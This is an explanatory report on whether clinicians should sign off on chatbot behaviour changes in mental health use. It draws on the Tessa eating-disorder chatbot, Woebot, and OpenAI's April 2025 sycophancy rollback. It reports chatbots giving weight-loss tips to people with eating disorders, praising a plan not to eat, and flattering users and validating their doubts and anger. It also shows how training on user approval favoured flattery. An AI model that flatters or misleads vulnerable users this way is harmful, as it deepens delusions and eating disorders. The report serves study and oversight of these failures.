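# Should clinicians sign off on changes to chatbot behaviour in mental health contexts?

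## How chatbots change and what a clinician could be asked to approve

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to compose replies piece by piece. Some people turn to chatbots when they are lonely, frightened or thinking about suicide. The company that runs a chatbot can change it at any time, so a person who returns after a month may get a different kind of answer to the same message.

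A behaviour change is any alteration by a developer that makes a deployed chatbot answer differently. Sign-off means that a named clinician must approve the change on record before the developer releases it. A clinician is someone licensed or registered to treat patients, such as a psychiatrist, psychologist, therapist or nurse. Companies, regulators and legislators already involve clinicians in decisions about chatbots, in quite different ways. Whether they should go as far as requiring sign-off depends partly on the kind of change and who controls it.

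### What developers alter after release

Retraining changes the model itself. The developer gives it further examples, or rewards some replies over others, which shifts the numerical values that determine its output (its weights). On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained to detect signs of distress more accurately and to point people to crisis services, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Most updates have no such purpose. In February 2026 OpenAI made the replies of GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone", and in March it cut down on teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers. It did not mention mental health in either note. Yet tone is a large part of what a distressed person gets from a chatbot, and a developer that sent clinicians only the updates labelled as mental health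 work would have left out both of these.

A developer can also change a chatbot without retraining the model by editing its system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. Such an edit may be a few sentences long. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates these instructions for its chatbot, Claude. Daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* reports that Anthropic added guidance on disordered eating when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt in January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational.

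Chatbots also use software outside the model. Filters, which engineers call classifiers, assess content and can block it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes filters that work in real time on text, images and audio. A router chooses which model answers. OpenAI's router had been sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, but in October 2025 OpenAI redirected many of them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. Someone who had picked a different model could therefore get a reply from GPT-5 Instant when they showed acute distress.

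Memory features change what information the model can use when it replies. The default model that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 makes more use of a person's past chats, files and connected email, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Nine days later the company described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), is that a request that looks harmless alone may look different beside what the same person wrote before. A reviewer who reads only single conversations will therefore miss part of what the feature does.

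The most drastic change is to withdraw a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March. Conversations begun with GPT-5.1 continued automatically with newer models.

Some changes are accidental, so nobody could have submitted them for approval. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spent thinking before it answered, and in doing so lowered a second setting by mistake; it restored that setting on 4 February. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a worse case from Anthropic's own account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to one Claude model.

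In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the system around it (prompts, filters, routers), or at the surface (for instance, differences between the chatbot and the version sold to other companies). They observe that governance frameworks concentrate on the model, while many changes happen in the system. A sign-off rule that applied only to new models would miss those changes.

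### Apps built on another company's model

A company can make a mental health app without owning a model. The app can send each message to a foundation model, a large model that one company makes and others build products on. It does this over an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The app maker writes its own instructions for the model and designs the screen, while the supplier controls everything else.

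How much the app then changes without its maker's involvement depends on how the maker requests the model. The maker can use an alias, a general name that the supplier points at newer versions over time, or the name of a dated snapshot that stays fixed. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists reliance on an alias among poor programming habits, because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind it can all change without notice.

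According to OpenAI's announcement, the company replaced its default model on 5 May 2026 and also put the new model behind the API name "chat-latest". Apps that used that name began to answer differently even though their developers had not changed any code.

App makers often cannot look up which model an alias currently stands for. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model suppliers' public documents and found that all nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list matching aliases to snapshots. One alias, "deepseek-chat", had stayed in service since May 2024 while DeepSeek used it for several successive models. This is awkward for regulated products. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a supplier's update can undermine an earlier validation and may call for a fresh assessment.

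Unannounced changes are also hard to detect from outside. Chishti and colleagues asked a Claude model to write a database function. Its code passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and they suspected that the supplier had made an unannounced change. But they also found that identical requests could pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

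Fixing the app to a snapshot delays a change of model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for chat variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice, and safety concerns can shorten any of these periods. A clinician at an app company could refuse a new model until the old one is retired. The company must then accept a replacement, change supplier or, in some cases, pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity to keep the old model running. Makers of custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people configure inside ChatGPT, have less choice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that custom GPTs built on a retired model move automatically to the closest newer one.

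Improvements to a chatbot do not always reach other companies' apps built on the same model either. Anthropic notes that changes to Claude's system prompt do not apply to its API, so another company's app would not receive the guidance on disordered eating that way, and the app maker would have to write its own.

### Kinds of product

The same model can power products that regulators treat very differently. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are for any use, including emotional support. Wellness and companion apps offer stress relief or company without claiming to treat an illness. US law defines medical devices as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and these can include software.

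The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied that idea to psychiatric conditions when its advisers met in November 2025 (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that general-purpose and wellness products often aren't classed as medical devices, even where people use them much as they would clinical care. A sign-off rule written for medical devices would therefore leave out the most widely used chatbots.

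### How many people are affected

The most widely used estimates of that audience come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. With that many users, the percentages equal about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so these figures cannot be added together.

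Software flagged these users, and nobody diagnosed them. OpenAI acknowledged that small errors matter a great deal when conditions are this rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. Missed cases would lower the count.

The user base has since grown. The research firm Sacra attributes a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, dated 2 November 2026, to OpenAI's Adam Fry. If the shares had stayed the same, that would be about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week. But the shares may well have changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially, and its models have changed many times since. In May 2026, OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no new share.

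### What a clinician could do about a change

OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a clinician who read 10,000 messages at random would expect to find one. Developers therefore assemble difficult conversations for testing. A regression test runs a fixed set of these conversations on every new version to check whether anything has become worse. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for safer deployment of language models, recommends doing this for each update. An automated grader is a model that scores another model's replies against written criteria, so people don't have to read every one. Rollback means returning users to the previous version after a faulty release. OpenAI did this in June 2025, when its monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content less than a week after an update to its o4-mini model.

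Clinicians can take part in all this in five ways, and only one of them is sign-off.

Clinicians can write content for a chatbot. In an app with scripted replies, a psychologist can write every sentence users read. A large language model generates its own sentences, so the closest equivalent is writing ideal answers for the developer. OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians assisted it in 2025 and that some of them did this.

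Clinicians can write the tests for a chatbot and so decide what counts as a bad reply. OpenAI developed evaluations with its network of physicians and psychologists and runs them on new models before release. Such tests still work on later versions that the clinicians never see. But the developer decides how many failures are too many unless the clinicians also set the pass mark.

Clinicians can advise the developer. For its safety summaries, OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when the system should create a note and how long the chatbot should take it into account. An adviser may have a good deal of influence, but the developer can still disregard the advice.

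Clinicians could be asked to approve changes, with the power to block them. Chishti and colleagues describe a similar engineering control, a "compatibility gate" that holds back an update for review if its results in any risk category fall below a set threshold. Sign-off would make the reviewer a named clinician whose refusal would block the update. In 2025, OpenAI listed its clinicians' activities as writing answers, analysing and rating replies, and giving guidance, but did not list a power to veto changes.

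Anyone with that power needs to know which replies to read. *RADE* offers a simple measure. The developer runs the same $N$ test requests on the old version and the new one, and counts the number, $k$, for which the two versions choose different types of outcome. The measure is the share that changed:

$$D = \frac{k}{N}$$

Types of outcome include answering, declining and escalating to a person. If 30 of 2,000 test conversations end in a different type of outcome after an update, $D$ is 1.5%, and the clinician can start with those 30. *RADE* acknowledges that $D$ does not register a change in what an answer contains. This matters in mental health because a chatbot that used to question a delusion and now agrees with it has "answered" both times, so a person or an automated grader still has to judge what it said.

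Finally, clinicians can audit changes after release. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health chatbot Woebot, describes one such system in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume. A head of "device vigilance" reviewed safety events after they happened, and a committee of a clinical psychologist, a staff physician and a paid outside physician met regularly to consider them. Audits can catch accidents and unannounced changes that nobody submits for approval, but only after people have received the chatbot's replies. Darcy found the system expensive, and worries that rules that are too slow and costly tempt companies to act as if they were unregulated.

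Supervising individual conversations is a different job from approving changes to a chatbot. A chapter of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes a licensed clinician who prescribes a chatbot to a patient, monitors how well it works and deals with any harm. In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, people monitored the exchanges and could step in. This supervision protects the patient in the conversation, but it gives the clinician no say over when the developer releases a new version, and perhaps no notice of it.

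## Tessa and Woebot: two apps written by clinicians

Before large language models, most mental health chatbots chose from replies that people had written in advance, so a clinician could read everything a chatbot might say before anyone used it. Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of eating disorders, and Woebot, a chatbot for anxiety and low mood, both began this way. Tessa's vendor later added generated replies, and in May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders. Woebot used only prewritten replies until its maker closed the app in June 2025.

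### Tessa's script and its trial

Tessa began as a substitute for paid moderators. Eating disorder specialists at several US universities had an online prevention programme, Student Bodies, which worked better when a person encouraged the participants. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that this encouragement was too expensive to offer to large numbers of people, so the specialists tried a chatbot instead. They adapted the programme into an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as body image, the media and critical comments. A private company, X2AI, supplied the software, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, helped to fund the work.

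Seven of the researchers (mental health professionals and supervised psychology students) then read transcripts every month for six months to check how the script worked in practice. They read up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, which took them at most 60 hours, plus eight one-hour meetings.

Tessa's team found that a harmless line could become harmful depending on what the user had just written. Tessa asked users to list things they liked about themselves. One answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. Another user, asked for a healthy eating goal, proposed not eating, and Tessa congratulated them. The team replaced the praise with a neutral thank-you, which neither rewarded nor challenged the idea. A clinician who read only the script, without users' replies, could easily have approved all of these lines.

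The reviewers relied on their own judgement, without written criteria, and did not measure how much they agreed. Even so, the work seems to have helped. In the 26,305 lines of user comments they read from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found only a few minor errors.

Some of Tessa's behaviour came from modules in X2AI's wider platform, which were outside the script and reacted to certain words. When one user wrote that negative talk about their body was only hurting them, the crisis module flagged this as self-harm, asked about suicide and got stuck in a loop. The researchers turned off most of these reactions but kept the crisis module. They could edit the script themselves, but they needed X2AI's engineers to fix many faults in the underlying software. Chan and colleagues called Tessa a hybrid because X2AI's AI also classified users' messages as positive or negative. *Ethical Challenges in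 AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial of this kind of chatbot. The researchers assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to the chatbot or to a waiting list, and followed them for six months. Worries about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

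The results on eating disorders themselves were more striking. The odds of remaining below the clinical threshold were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six. But the chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or belief in a thin ideal, and its benefit for overall eating disorder symptoms was no longer significant at six months. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting nothing. This was decent evidence for a cheap prevention programme, but only for the scripted version.

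### The upgrade

After the trial, NEDA agreed to make Tessa available, according to The Hospitalist. X2AI renamed itself Cass, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), and ran Tessa for NEDA as a free service.

In 2022 Cass changed Tessa's software. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, gives the fullest account. Cass's founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had made a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could give answers that none of the specialists had written.

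Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the organisation about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true, since a contract can provide for upgrades without requiring the vendor to announce each one. The report quotes no clause that would settle the matter. NEDA seems to have believed that Tessa was still the scripted program. Gizmodo was puzzled by how firmly NEDA insisted, even after the complaints, that Tessa was not AI.

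NEDA had already forwarded screenshots in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation. They showed Tessa dividing snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Ostroff considered this typical of the diet culture that harms people with eating disorders. The wording soon disappeared from Tessa. Rauws said it came from the script and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the clinical psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, denied that her team had written it.

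One possible source is the library of the vendor, X2AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*, the scripted modules in X2AI's general mental health chatbot, Tess, included a set of eating tips called "Depression diet". *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that a health system had adapted Tess to support weight management in adolescents. There is no direct evidence that either of these became part of Tessa.

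Rauws said that in early 2023 NEDA reported another answer that broke its guidelines, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it straight away. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA saw a generated answer months before the public did, but may not have realised that the software had composed it.

NEDA was meanwhile preparing to give Tessa a bigger role. On 31 March 2023 Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Her email presented Tessa as part of what would follow the helpline, although she later said the two decisions were separate. NPR reported the closure on 24 May.

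Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and within a few exchanges it was giving her tips on losing weight. Gizmodo reported that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, received similar advice. NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's claims in a statement it later deleted, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. In its statement, NEDA conceded that Tessa might have given harmful information, as Morris (2023) also reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. NEDA and Cass both apologised. Tessa had 2,500 users, according to Gizmodo, and Maxwell pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many of them had received such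 advice.

### Which approval would have stopped it

The specialists had checked their scripted conversations with unusual care, but approving the script did not help. The upgrade added another source of replies, which didn't require changing any of those conversations.

A specialist with the power to block changes would very probably have refused this one. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that her team had written all the responses in advance because AI was not ready for this group. But she could only have refused a change she knew about. NEDA would have needed a contract requiring Cass to tell it about any behaviour change and wait for a named specialist's approval before releasing it. The contract would have had to define "behaviour change" broadly, because a vendor can sincerely regard a question-and-answer feature as a software improvement rather than new clinical content. If Rauws described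 the actual contract correctly, it instead authorised the feature in advance.

Even a good clause works only if the vendor honours it. A technical control would be stronger. Cass could have kept NEDA on a fixed version until NEDA itself switched. But Cass would then have had to maintain a separate copy for one client, which a company providing a free service has little reason to do.

If Cass had asked for a clinical review, the reviewer's specialism would have mattered. Maxwell said the advice might sound benign to most people, but its focus on weight loss made it dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A clinician from another field might have approved it. The October complaint suggests another gap. If that advice came from a script, as Rauws says, a rule requiring approval only for generative features would not have caught it. Approval would have had to cover every module that could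 send a reply, including those Cass shared between clients.

Regular checks after release would have been the cheapest protection. In January 2022, the year of the upgrade, Chan and colleagues had advised developers to keep reading transcripts even after a program was finished, because any change could introduce new faults. They had seen this in 2020, when adding a reminder message prevented users from unsubscribing. Such checks might have found the new answers well before May 2023. Instead, Cass learned of both earlier problems from NEDA.

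Two of Tessa's developers have since worked with other chatbots. Fitzsimmons-Craft is the principal investigator of a trial in which at-risk teenagers use a chatbot from another company, Wysa, according to Power, a clinical trial listing site. Veeva, another listing site, gives a target of 400 participants aged 13 to 17. Nicholas Jacobson, a co-author of the paper on Tessa's design, later led the development of Therabot, which VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes as the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

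Other eating disorder researchers have kept using scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a rule-based chatbot that clinicians designed with people who had recovered from eating disorders.

### How Woebot's staff wrote and checked its replies

Alison Darcy, a clinical research psychologist, launched Woebot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Its techniques came mainly from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question distorted thoughts. Woebot Health, the company she founded, required its own writers to compose every line and its clinicians to review it. For programmes meant for clinical use, the company also had the conversations rated as a whole for how closely they followed established treatment.

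Woebot used AI for a narrower task, which Woebot Health (2024) describes in a leaflet. Software sorted what users typed into categories, such as their mood or the type of problem, and used these to pick the next part of the conversation. If someone wrote that their co-workers disliked them, Woebot might suggest that they were dealing with anxiety and a relationship problem, then ask whether that was right so they could correct it. Other software looked for worrying language and offered a list of crisis services when it found any, but nobody at the company monitored conversations in real time.

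Clinicians approved Woebot's replies, and software selected which one to send, much as in Tessa. Retraining that software could change which reply a person received without changing the script. But Woebot Health employed the writers and clinicians and decided whether the app would generate text, so no outside vendor could turn on a generative feature without the company's knowledge.

The drawback was that conversations could feel generic. A writer for Scientific American who told Woebot about a work deadline received stock questions about distorted thinking, and concluded that it responded in much the same way whatever the problem. Making a scripted chatbot more specific means writing and reviewing more branches, and users will still bring up things that nobody expected. Woebot Health had evidence that its approach was useful, and cited 18 trials in its app store listing, though these ranged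 from quick pilots to full clinical trials.

### Why Woebot was slow to use language models

In 2023 Woebot Health argued publicly that large language models were not ready for mental health care. They could invent facts and state them confidently. Some had called users bad people or declared love for them, which the company considered especially damaging for someone in distress. It also objected to training chatbots to hold people's attention rather than to help them get better.

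Later that year it tested generated replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial in which 81 adults used a version of Woebot with generated replies and 79 used a scripted version with the same features. Clinicians advised on the model's instructions, which included bans on diagnosing and giving medical advice. Messages that suggested a clear intention to harm oneself or others never reached the model, and software checked each reply before the user saw it.

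Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version, in which every line had been through clinical review. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot. In a Woebot Health post, Darcy reported that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but added that the trial was too small to detect one. Darcy suspected that language models would help more with keeping people engaged than with the therapy techniques, which experienced clinicians had already refined.

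After the trial, two members of the team checked each of the 2,207 generated replies against the rules and found no violations. They considered a few replies undesirable, though no rule forbade them. For example, when one user wrote only that they were hungover, the app answered that a hangover could mean having had a good time.

The results are encouraging but limited. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all 15 authors at the time. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, the people for whom a bad reply could matter most. The full review was possible only because the trial was small. Each participant received about 27 generated replies in two weeks, so at the same rate 100,000 users would receive about 2.7 million.

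In March 2024 the company still did not use language models to write replies for ordinary users, partly out of caution and partly because the trial had given it little reason to hurry.

### Why the app closed

Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Both had been problems before the company tried to add generative AI. Language models brought more uncertainty, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on them.

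At least in these accounts, Darcy did not blame the cost of having people write the replies. The writers and clinical reviewers must have been expensive, but the company had paid for them for eight years. The FDA's requirements were a separate burden, which also applied to scripted products. In 2021 the agency gave "breakthrough" status, which is not an authorisation, to WB001, a scripted programme for postpartum depression. The company later announced that it had enrolled the first patient in a pivotal trial, a large study that a company runs to support an application.

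The FDA's requirements also cannot fully explain why the existing app was shut down. Woebot Health had been offering it without authorisation, and Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* carries a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot for Adults or its sister products. The company could presumably have kept offering the app if the business had been profitable.

There are signs that Woebot did not earn enough. The Daily Beast put total investment at about $123.5 million, a lot to recover from a wellness app. The company pulled out of the UK in April 2023, according to Racing Welfare (2023), a charity that offered Woebot to its users. In the US it made deals with hospital groups and a payroll company, and sold monthly subscriptions to health plans. A brochure for health plans gave a figure of 1.5 million users by October 2024, but that was the total since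 launch and is weak evidence of income. FDA authorisation might have let the company sell Woebot as a treatment, at a higher price. If so, the FDA's requirements blocked the company's best route to a profit, and the app could not support the company without authorisation. This is an inference, since Darcy's own explanation concentrated on the FDA.

Darcy kept the company going with a team of nine, who began work on a new product that would stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. In 2026 Woebot Health's *Leadership Board* page still listed her as chief executive, and the website invited visitors to join an interest list.

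## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

ChatGPT does not follow a script that a clinician could read in advance, so OpenAI can only check a new version by sampling what it writes. In April 2025 it sampled an update's responses, found most of them good and released the update to everyone. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had started to flatter people and agree with them far too readily, a fault engineers call sycophancy.

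OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. Their account differs from OpenAI's on one important point.

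### What the update did

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Other replies were more worrying. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. Tessa's reviewers could replace the line that congratulated someone on a plan not to eat, but GPT-4o's agreeableness could affect any reply it composed.

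Agreement from a chatbot is a particular problem in mental health because some illnesses distort what people believe about themselves and the world. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may need a listener who doubts them. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and studies suggest that such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

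This version was in general use for only about four days, and it is unclear how much harm it did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, but they did not attribute these cases to the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the update deepened Alice Carrier's attachment to ChatGPT. Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer, killed herself in July 2025. The complaint's dated example of a sycophantic reply is from 21 April, three days before the release began. If the transcript is accurate, it is better evidence that GPT-4o was already too agreeable than of the update's effects.

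### What had changed in training

When OpenAI retrains a model, it rewards the replies that score highest. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

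A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is a weighted average of the main signal, $m$, and user approval, $u$:

$$R = (1-w)\,m + w\,u$$

In an invented example, a candid reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply has the higher combined score as long as $w$ is below 0.25. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed the main signal or asked for a more flattering model.

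OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and trained it on newer data. It tested each change separately and each looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they caused the trouble. A clinician who reviewed the changes one at a time would therefore have had little reason to reject any of them.

### The checks before release

Engineers produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The version OpenAI released became known internally as HH.

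The automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but it had not yet made that work part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test astonished some outside experts. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

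OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked whether malicious users could get a model to help them cause harm, though they also covered answers to questions about suicide and health. HH passed these tests, but a model can handle an explicit question about suicide correctly and still encourage someone who is angry, grandiose or starving themselves. OpenAI reserved its more intensive adversarial testing for frontier models and risky new features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

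Expert testers also talked to each new model, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". They were experienced model designers, and OpenAI did not describe them as clinicians. Some reported that HH "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Employees remembered a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the discussion never became a formal test finding, but if the employees are right, the company knew of more than a vague unease.

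Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving candidate models to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The ratings were weak evidence because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on similar ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing.

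Whether users came back each day was no better a sign that they were all right. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, along with survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, OpenAI had evidence from its own research that a rise in use was not a reliable sign that vulnerable people were doing well.

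### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update had good test results, but some testers disliked how it felt, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It chose to release the update because users had reacted well, and a week later called this "the wrong call". By then, the proportion of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. The testers had no comparable measure and evidently could not block the release.

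The decision to release the update was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. A company that stopped an update whenever an experienced tester felt uneasy might release very few. It is hard to judge how much weight this objection deserved, because OpenAI did not disclose how often testers had objected to versions that later caused no trouble. But the objection concerned a fault that the company's tests could not detect, so good test results were no reason to dismiss it.

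### The rollback

After watching users' reactions for two days, OpenAI decided to act on Sunday 27 April. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was itself a hurried change to the chatbot's behaviour. A rule requiring a clinician to approve every such change would have needed an emergency exception or a clinician on call that night.

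The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly criticised for this. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Signs of trouble had appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other executives received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how many people were having such conversations.

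### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving the model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would also announce subtle updates and their known limitations.

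This comes close to sign-off, but OpenAI did not mention clinicians or say who would give the approval. That September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reported that more than 90 physicians had contributed to its research on mental health conversations. The company was also consulting a council of experts on well-being, but said it remained accountable for its choices. Clinicians later helped to write tests.

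There is reasonable evidence that the models improved. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance, as Fortune (2025) reported. Outside researchers largely agreed. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did markedly better in simulated crises but still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

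OpenAI has also announced some quite small changes, including the early 2026 tone adjustments described earlier. It is much harder to establish whether the company has ever blocked a launch because of a model's personality. OpenAI did not promise in either post-mortem to publish such refusals, and companies have little reason to announce updates they abandoned. The o4-mini rollback of June 2025 is mixed evidence, because the monitoring worked but the checks before release had again missed a fault, barely a month after the promise.

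The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A memo attached to the announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Although this did not break the promise of 2 May, anyone who wanted to block a popular version would be arguing against a company target.

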